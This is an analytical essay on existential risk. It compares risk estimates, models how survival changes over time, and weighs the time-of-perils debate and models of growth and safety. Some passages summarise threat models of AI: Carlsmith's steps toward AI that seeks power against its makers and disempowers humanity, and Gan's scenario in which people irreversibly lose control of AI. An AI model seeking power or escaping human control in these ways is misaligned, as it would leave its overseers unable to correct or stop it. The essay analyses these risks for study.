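| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered disease | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 3.3% | – | – |
| Other human-made dangers | 2% | – | – |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | – |
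| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | – | – |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and similar | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 9% |

The columns do not add up exactly because Ord rounded his figures, humanity can suffer only one final catastrophe, and the superforecasters estimated their total separately.

More than half of Ord's total comes from unaligned AI. Only a few companies and governments can afford to develop the most capable models, so a catastrophe from one of these models would require only a serious mistake by one developer, perhaps while racing against others, and not the spread of destructive power. This supports premise 3, that someone uses the capability, and is close to Bostrom's Type-2a vulnerability, where the danger comes from a few powerful actors. Falling AI prices could later put the same danger in many more hands,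 unless the first such model causes a catastrophe before it becomes cheap.

Nuclear war is a danger from governments, and climate change comes from billions of people each doing a little harm. That leaves engineered disease as the only named item that clearly fits premise 1, though a state or a careless laboratory could also cause it. Ord gives it 3.3% a century. At that rate, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving 300 years and a 71% chance of surviving 1,000. Some of the unforeseen and other dangers may also be cheap weapons, including the black balls in Bostrom's urn. If all of them were, the risk would be about 8.4% a century, and the chances of surviving those periods would fall to 77% and 41%.

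Ord's estimate makes cheap biological weapons a serious danger, but the superforecasters' figure for extinction from engineered disease is over 300 times lower. Ord also counts collapses that leave survivors and covers a somewhat longer period, but these differences can hardly explain so large a gap. On the superforecasters' figure, the danger is remote. Cheap biological weapons account for about 1% of the risk of extinction, and the same rate over 1,000 years would give about a 1 in 800 chance of ending humanity.

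### Survival against the settlement date

If the chance of catastrophe over t years is p, and the hazard stays constant, the yearly hazard is

h = −ln(1 − p) / t

For Ord, p is one in six and t is 100, so h is about 0.18% a year. The table applies the same formula to the other estimates, counting time from the end of 2026. It also includes 2070 to 2230 as the range of dates for the first independent settlement, based on Musk's estimate with an allowance for delay.

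| Estimate | What it counts | Hazard per year | Survive to 2070 | 100 years | To 2230 | 300 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: 1% by 2100 | Extinction | 0.013% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 96% | 88% |
| Experts, 2022: 6% by 2100 | Extinction | 0.079% | 97% | 92% | 85% | 79% | 45% |
| Ord, 2020: 1 in 6 in 100 years | Existential catastrophe | 0.18% | 92% | 83% | 69% | 58% | 16% |
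| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress: 15% by 2100 | Over a tenth of humanity dies | 0.22% | 91% | 80% | 64% | 52% | 11% |
| Rees, 2003: 50% by 2100 | End of present civilisation | 0.71% | 73% | 49% | 23% | 12% | 0.08% |

If the first independent settlement comes in 2070, humanity probably wins the race on every row. If it comes in 2230, the chance of winning ranges from 97% for the superforecasters to 23% for Rees, who said only that the odds were no better than even. The lowest two rows also overstate the danger to expansion, because civilisation could recover from many of the events they count, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, which would leave more than seven billion people alive.

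If a civilisation faces Ord's one-in-six risk in every century before it spreads, its chance of survival falls to one half after 380 years. At that rate, it would take about 3,800 years to reduce the survivors to one in a thousand, the fraction that an empty sky might require. Ord can therefore be right about the danger to humanity without self-destruction being the Great Filter.

The forecasters expect the hazard to change over time. In the 2026 panel's rapid scenario, the median chance of a catastrophe from AI is 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. That is about 0.21% a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.11% a year afterwards, so the hazard halves. The superforecasters of 2022 gave extinction from AI a 0.03% chance by 2050 and a 0.38% chance by 2100, which implies that the hazard rises nearly fivefold after 2050.

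The timing of the danger matters because an early one leaves no time for settlement. If all of Ord's one in six falls before 2070 and no risk follows, the chance of surviving to settle space in 2070 is 83% rather than 92%. The chance is still 83% if settlement takes 1,000 years, so settling sooner within that period would not help.

The table also treats the danger as over once people found the first settlement, but Ord thinks distance gives almost no protection against a hostile AI. If a settlement removed all the risk from war, disease, environmental damage and natural disasters, but none of the risk from AI or from unforeseen and other dangers, the remaining risk on his figures would be about 15% a century, compared with 17% without the settlement. If people founded the settlement after 100 years, humanity's chance of lasting 1,000 years would rise only from 16% to 20%. Even if AI were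 the only danger left, that chance would be 32%.

### What the objections change

The most common objection is that nobody has evidence for numbers like these. *Critical review of The Precipice* mainly criticises Ord's estimate of one in six, and points out that most of it comes from AI, engineered disease and dangers he could not specify. Ord accepts that the evidence on AI is far from conclusive, but replies that a sceptic who starts near zero and waits for proof has also chosen a starting point. Because there is so little evidence, the estimate depends heavily on that choice.

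Another approach is to break the danger into steps, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did for AI that seeks power against its makers' wishes. He gave a 65% chance that systems capable enough to pose this danger would become feasible by 2070, 80% that people would have strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe ones would be much harder to build, 65% that some would seek power in very damaging ways, 40% that this would permanently disempower humanity, and 95% that the result would be an existential catastrophe. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying them gives about 5%. This lets readers see which step they reject. But the total still depends on six guesses, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

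Who is surveyed affects the results at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question put to AI researchers for the audience at a Harvard event and reported a median of about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People who already fear extinction are more likely to attend such an event. In February 2026, 59 leaders in work on existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who think the danger is negligible seldom choose that career.

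The tournament's experts were also a skewed sample. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The superforecasters may be biased too, because they earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a year or two, where expecting little change is usually right.

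Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly criticised the survey of AI researchers, and noted the effective altruism movement's growing focus on AI as a threat to humanity. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered common criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team invited everyone who had published at leading AI conferences, offered payment, and limited what people could learn about the questions before agreeing to take part. These steps make it less likely that the replies came mainly from worried researchers, though only about 15% of those invited responded.

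A third difficulty is that a guess looks like a measurement when it is given as a precise number. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* attributes an estimate of nearly one in five to Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The figure was the median answer in an informal survey of attendees at a 2008 conference.

In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among experts, who had thought about the subject before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this on either group. Even a tenfold shift would bring Ord's estimate in the table close to that of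 the superforecasters.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to build scenarios rather than planning around single figures, and choosing in advance which observations would make people revise the forecasts. For this race, one such observation would be a trial in which most novices, with AI's help, completed every step of building a harmless virus. That result would be a reason to move from the superforecasters' figure for engineered disease towards Ord's.

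Some of the estimates already include the efforts that people will make to avoid disaster. Ord thought the risk this century would be about one in three without such efforts, but that humanity would probably do enough to halve it, which gives his one in six. If the risk stayed at one in three a century, the chance of survival would be 67% after 100 years, 30% after 300 and less than 2% after 1,000. Anyone who applies his one in six to civilisations in general is therefore assuming that they, too, would notice the danger and halve the risk.

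## Whether the risk keeps rising or falls

If Ord's one-in-six risk recurred every century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Anyone who accepts that estimate and still expects a long future must think that the danger will fall. The "time of perils" view is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a lasting low level if humanity survives the present period. The name comes from Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), which imagines many worlds where intelligent beings invent technology and then realise that the same knowledge can save lives or take them on a vast scale. Some of them limit what people may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", and the rest perish.

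In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everybody would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of humanity, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. In 2011 he wrote that people now live at the "hinge of history". He thought that if they act wisely for a few more centuries, their descendants could spread through the galaxy. Ord's book takes its title from a similar idea, that humanity is at a precipice, a period of unusually high risk. He dates this period from the first atomic test in 1945 and doubts that it can last more than a few centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risk or succumb to it.

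Humanity could have a long future even if the risk never reached zero. If it dropped to one in 10,000 a century and stayed there, humanity would last a million years on average. But the risk must stay low. If it returned to 20% in one century out of every ten, the chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about 11%, even if the other centuries were perfectly safe.

### How wealth might buy safety

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wise enough to control its own power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, looked for a cause that did not depend on wisdom. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a draft that became a working paper in 2020, described an economy that produces ordinary goods and safety goods, such as pollution controls, locks on nuclear weapons and secure laboratories. The hazard rate is

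h = k × C^ε / H^β

where C is total consumption, H is the total output of safety goods and k is a constant. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the hazard and how strongly safety lowers it. If ε is 1 and β is 0.8, doubling both consumption and safety raises the hazard by 15%. To keep the hazard steady while consumption doubles, safety must grow by a factor of 2.4.

If society devotes a fixed share of its workers and scientists to safety, the hazard falls to zero when β is larger than ε and grows without limit when ε is larger. Aschenbrenner treats the difference as a measure of "the fragility of the world". But a society can change that share, and he argues that a richer one would want to raise it.

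Philip Trammell, the economist who had supervised the draft, joined him in writing a simpler successor. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, assumed that technology grows at a steady rate and that a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety:

h = k × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which determines how much people could consume, and x is the fraction of that amount they do consume. Better technology raises the hazard, and a lower x reduces it.

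The planner gives up more as the world gets richer, because extra consumption matters less and there is more to lose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, at 1.5, in line with common estimates. People who consume nine times the amount that makes life barely worth living, roughly the present level in the model, would then value a year of life at four years' consumption. At 100 times that amount, they would value it at 18 years' consumption.

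The hazard rises at first, while the planner accepts every new technology, and falls later, when safety becomes worth the sacrifice. Economists have described a similar pattern for pollution, the environmental Kuznets curve, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner call theirs an existential risk Kuznets curve.

In their simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year in 2024 and peaks at nearly 0.18% around 2049. It then falls slowly, eventually halving about every 170 years. In the simulation, humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe. Two centuries after the peak, people forgo more than 90% of what they could consume, but they consume over four times as much as they did when the hazard peaked.

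Most of the danger in the simulation comes after the hazard has started to fall. The first independent settlement is likely to come between 2070 and 2230, and the chance of surviving is about 93% to the earlier date and a little under 80% to the later one. On these settings, the time of perils would last beyond the first independent settlement.

These figures illustrate the model and are not evidence about the real hazard. The 0.1% matches the figure that economists simply assumed in the Stern Review. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the other settings to make the hump easy to see.

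### When the hazard does not fall

Permanent survival is possible in this model only if γ is greater than 1. The benefit of consumption then has an upper limit, so a rich planner gains little from consuming more and will give up a lot of consumption to avoid disaster. If γ is below 1, extra consumption remains valuable enough that the planner accepts a constant hazard, which guarantees an eventual catastrophe. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard keeps falling, but too slowly for its sum over time to stay finite, so catastrophe is still certain eventually.

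Safety measures must also be powerful enough (in the model, β must exceed α). Otherwise people could keep the hazard down only by consuming less and less, until poverty ended the civilisation anyway. Similarly, in Aschenbrenner's first version, no allocation of workers and scientists can prevent a catastrophe if consumption raises the hazard much more strongly than safety lowers it and the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

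Even a slowdown in growth can make catastrophe certain. If technology grew in proportion to the cube of time instead of by a constant percentage, the planner would get richer too slowly and the hazard would fall too slowly to avoid catastrophe. With the simulation's settings, permanent survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time.

### Stagnation and speed

If technology stopped, the hazard would stay where it was, and a constant hazard makes an eventual catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. Aschenbrenner concluded in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

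This reasoning treats the danger as state risk, which builds up each year that people live with a dangerous technology. Faster progress then helps because people spend less time at each dangerous level, but the benefit can be small. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead today raises the chance of permanent survival by only about 0.7 percentage points.

Transition risk comes from inventing something new, like drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn. Drawing the same balls faster does not change how many of them are black. But hurrying adds risk if several risky experiments are more dangerous at once than one after another. In the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they accept that permanent stagnation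 can lower transition risk, but say that the safest growth rate is still above zero if there is any state risk.

Suppose a civilisation takes T years to get through a dangerous set of inventions. Existing weapons add 0.001 to its total hazard each year, and the inventions add 10/T in total, so rushing makes them more dangerous. The safest choice is 100 years, when each source adds 0.1 and the total is 0.2. Taking either 50 or 200 years would raise the total to 0.25. If existing weapons were ten times less dangerous, the safest choice would be about 316 years.

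The safest speed therefore depends on how dangerous the world already is. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, raises the possibility that risk still has far to rise before it peaks, in which case stopping growth might be better than continuing. Trammell gave an example in the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the forum post in which Aschenbrenner announced his draft. He supposed that the current hazard was 1% a century and that stopping growth would reduce it to 0.8%.

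At a risk of 0.8% a century, a civilisation has a 50% chance of surviving about 8,600 years, far longer than it would probably have to wait to settle space. The simulation's present-day risk is about ten times as high, so the case against stagnation looks much weaker on Trammell's numbers. Complete stagnation would also prevent settlement, but a civilisation that stopped only its most dangerous research could use that time to spread.

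### Rivalry between states

Carl Shulman objected that imagining a single planner who weighs consumption against danger is "assuming away approximately all of the problem", in a criticism that a commenter quoted under Aschenbrenner's forum post. Such a planner would never have built nuclear arsenals, and would have prepared properly for Covid after earlier coronavirus outbreaks. Even the largest country contains only a small part of humanity, so it gets only a small part of the benefit when it makes the world safer. Fear of a rival can also drive a state to build dangerous weapons, however rich it is.

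The first of these problems alone can overturn the simulation's result. Suppose the world consists of 25 equal countries. A country that restrains itself bears the full cost but lowers the world's hazard by only a twenty-fifth as much as if every country did the same. If each country considers only its own citizens, it waits until it is much richer before giving anything up. By Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formulas, the hazard still rises and then falls, but it peaks about 120 years later, at nearly 2% a year, and the chance of permanent survival drops from 65% to about 1%.

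Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that they assume the best possible policy, and that a severe and lasting failure could reverse their conclusions. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) replace the single planner with a race to build AI as capable as humans. They find that the danger depends on market structure, available resources and the institutions that influence how much developers spend on speed and on safety. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of his later writing on AI, cites political scientist Nathan Sears's argument that twentieth-century efforts to remove existential threats failed because states put national security ahead of humanity's.

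The form of the equation is open to question too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a given percentage rise in technology always raises the hazard by the same percentage. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) tries a version in which steady economic growth adds the same amount to the hazard every year. No data show which version is closer to the truth. Without any safety measures, a hazard that starts at 0.1% and grows by 2% a year reaches 1% after about 115 years. If it instead rose every year by the amount it gained in the first, it would take 450 years. A civilisation could settle other planets in the extra 335 years or so.

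### Thorstad's case against the time of perils

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* asks what follows if the danger stays high. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value v, and that each carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk r stays at 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one. If r stays at 0.1%, the future is worth 999 such centuries. People who think the risk is both high and permanent must therefore expect a short future.

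In this model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whatever the risk was to begin with. A tenth of a 20% risk is a much larger cut than a tenth of a 0.1% risk, but it protects a much shorter future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

The result changes if the risk later falls sharply and stays low. The table shows how many centuries of value the same cut would be worth if the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period.

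| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% a century | Later risk of 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reducing risk has enormous value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. (For two dangerous centuries followed by a 0.1% risk, Thorstad's text gives 160, but the formula and the paper's table give 16.)

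Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, but future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad called the time of perils, the hypothesis that risk is high now but will later fall, "probably false". The published paper makes the milder claim that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

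Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why humanity would become so much wiser or how that would reduce the risk. Greater unity would help, but uniting the world would make existential risk only 20 times as important to a country with 5% of the world's people, and about six times as important to India or China. Thorstad considers even a twentyfold increase far too small, which is probably right for a future of millions of years. But in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a twentyfold increase in the weight each country gives the risk would cut the later hazard roughly elevenfold, enough to determine whether most civilisations survive the next few centuries.

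Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve among the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects that the main dangers come from technology, whereas in Aschenbrenner's first model they come from consumption. Safety research can also create dangers, as with asteroid deflection, and states may spend far less on safety than they should. Space settlement would not end the perils either, because it gives little protection against the largest risks.

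Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model is robust to Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft. The newer model answers the point about consumption, since the hazard now depends directly on technology, but it doesn't answer the point about how states really behave.

Defenders of the time of perils hypothesis also argue that even a small chance of its being true can dominate the calculation. If there is a 1% chance that two dangerous centuries will lead to a later risk of 0.01%, that possibility alone adds 1.6 centuries to the value of the cut in risk, compared with 0.1 without it. Thorstad accepts the arithmetic but replies that the hypothesis is a strong claim, and that giving it even a small probability requires an argument, because few quantities in nature rise quickly, fall by several orders of magnitude and then stay low for ever.

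*High risk, low reward* deliberately leaves out one such argument, that advanced AI might let a single authority manage every other danger. A benevolent and permanent authority could reduce the risk as quickly as the hypothesis requires, but a tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe.

### Choosing the order of inventions

In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, especially those that guard against other technologies. He expects a civilisation that keeps doing research to eventually discover every important technology. People may therefore have little influence over which technologies are invented, but some influence over the order.

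Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of how much the order can matter. Suppose safety measures improve on a fixed timetable and divide the hazard by the square of the time elapsed, while technology multiplies it by the square root of the time. The hazard then falls fast enough to give a civilisation some chance of surviving for ever. If technology speeds up until its multiplier grows faster than in proportion to time, but safety measures do not speed up, the total hazard becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. Their advice to welcome growth therefore applies to growth that also speeds up safety measures.

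Nobody knows how long people can hold back a particular technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) interprets the mathematician John von Neumann as thinking that a delay of several years might be feasible, and says this could be quite valuable if very powerful AI is close. Biologists have already postponed making mirror bacteria, and inspectors have kept enriched uranium scarce for much longer.

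Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out a plan of this kind for AI. A leading company first uses all its computing power for safety research, then develops more capable models. Its computing power quadruples every year, so after a year's delay it can follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the rest to serve customers or do more safety research.

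The model starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed brings a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Gan estimates that doing safety research first could cut this to 8%, but customers would get 13% less value from the company's AI over five years. The plan must keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and delay no milestone by more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's central assumption, no plan can meet both limits. Nobody has measured that productivity, so the 8% is an estimate of what doing safety research first might achieve if the research works.

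In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more permissive approach called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defenders, such as secure software and protection against disease, and prefers those that work without a powerful central authority. Bostrom's proposal also includes speeding up defences, and that part needs the least agreement because anyone can pay for a defence without persuading others to stop anything.

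In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher doubt that this would be enough, because some weapons, including biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. Buterin made some concession to this view in 2025, when he suggested that governments might need a way to cut the world's computing power by 90% or more for a year or two, to give defenders time to prepare.

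By 2026 people had funded several projects that fit the idea, though few of them use Buterin's label:

| Project | Purpose | Scale or result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA | Software that finds and repairs flaws by itself | In the 2025 final, teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 |
| Project Glasswing | Early access for defenders to an AI model that finds flaws | Reports have far outrun repairs |
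| Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab | Earlier detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines | £100 million of public money promised |
| Safeguarded AI, run by Britain's research agency ARIA | Mathematical guarantees for AI that controls important systems | £59 million |
| Balvi, a fund that Buterin started | Research on Covid and other airborne diseases | Grants to many small projects |

The DARPA systems repaired about 80% of the flaws they found. When defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find, more searching by both sides starts to favour them. But the organisers had planted those flaws for a test, so the repairs did not have to go through maintainers and owners, a process that has held Glasswing back.

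These projects all speed up defence rather than slow the development of dangerous technology. Ord estimated in 2020 that the world spent only about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out regulation and safety measures that people adopt for other reasons.

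### What each theory predicts

Nobody can observe the existential hazard directly, but the theories make different predictions about things that people can observe.

| Theory | What we should observe | The record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Risk keeps rising with technology | Attack gets cheaper faster than prevention in one field after another | True of finding software flaws compared with repairing them; unproven for disease |
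| Wealth buys safety | Richer societies give up a growing share of their income for safety | True of medicine and air travel; much less so of preparing for pandemics |
| Rivalry drives the danger | Arsenals follow treaties and tension more closely than income | Russia's arsenal shrank by thousands of warheads in the 1990s while its economy collapsed |
| Most danger comes from new inventions | Accidents cluster soon after new systems enter service | Castle Bravo tested a new bomb design, and the satellites that misled Petrov's unit had entered service only the year before |
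| Most danger comes from existing weapons | Near misses continue at a similar rate as systems age | Chatham House's 13 nuclear incidents are spread over 40 years |
| People can choose the order of inventions | Defences are ready before the weapons they are meant to stop | Mirror bacteria do not exist, but neither does a proven defence against them |

Rivalry between countries explains the history of nuclear arsenals better than wealth does. If countries bought more safety as they grew richer, Russia would not have cut its arsenal just as Russians became poorer. It made the cuts because the Cold War had ended, though poverty may have helped by making old warheads expensive to keep. Since then the nuclear powers have become much richer, but they have let their last major arms control treaty expire.

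The theories are hard to tell apart by watching the hazard alone. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation the hazard rises until about 2049 before it falls, so a rising hazard until then would fit either theory. The share of income that people give up for safety would be an earlier sign, because in their model the hazard can fall only if that share grows. In the simulation people give up nothing before the peak, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider unrealistic. If they change the equation so that spending starts earlier, the hazard still rises for a while as spending grows.
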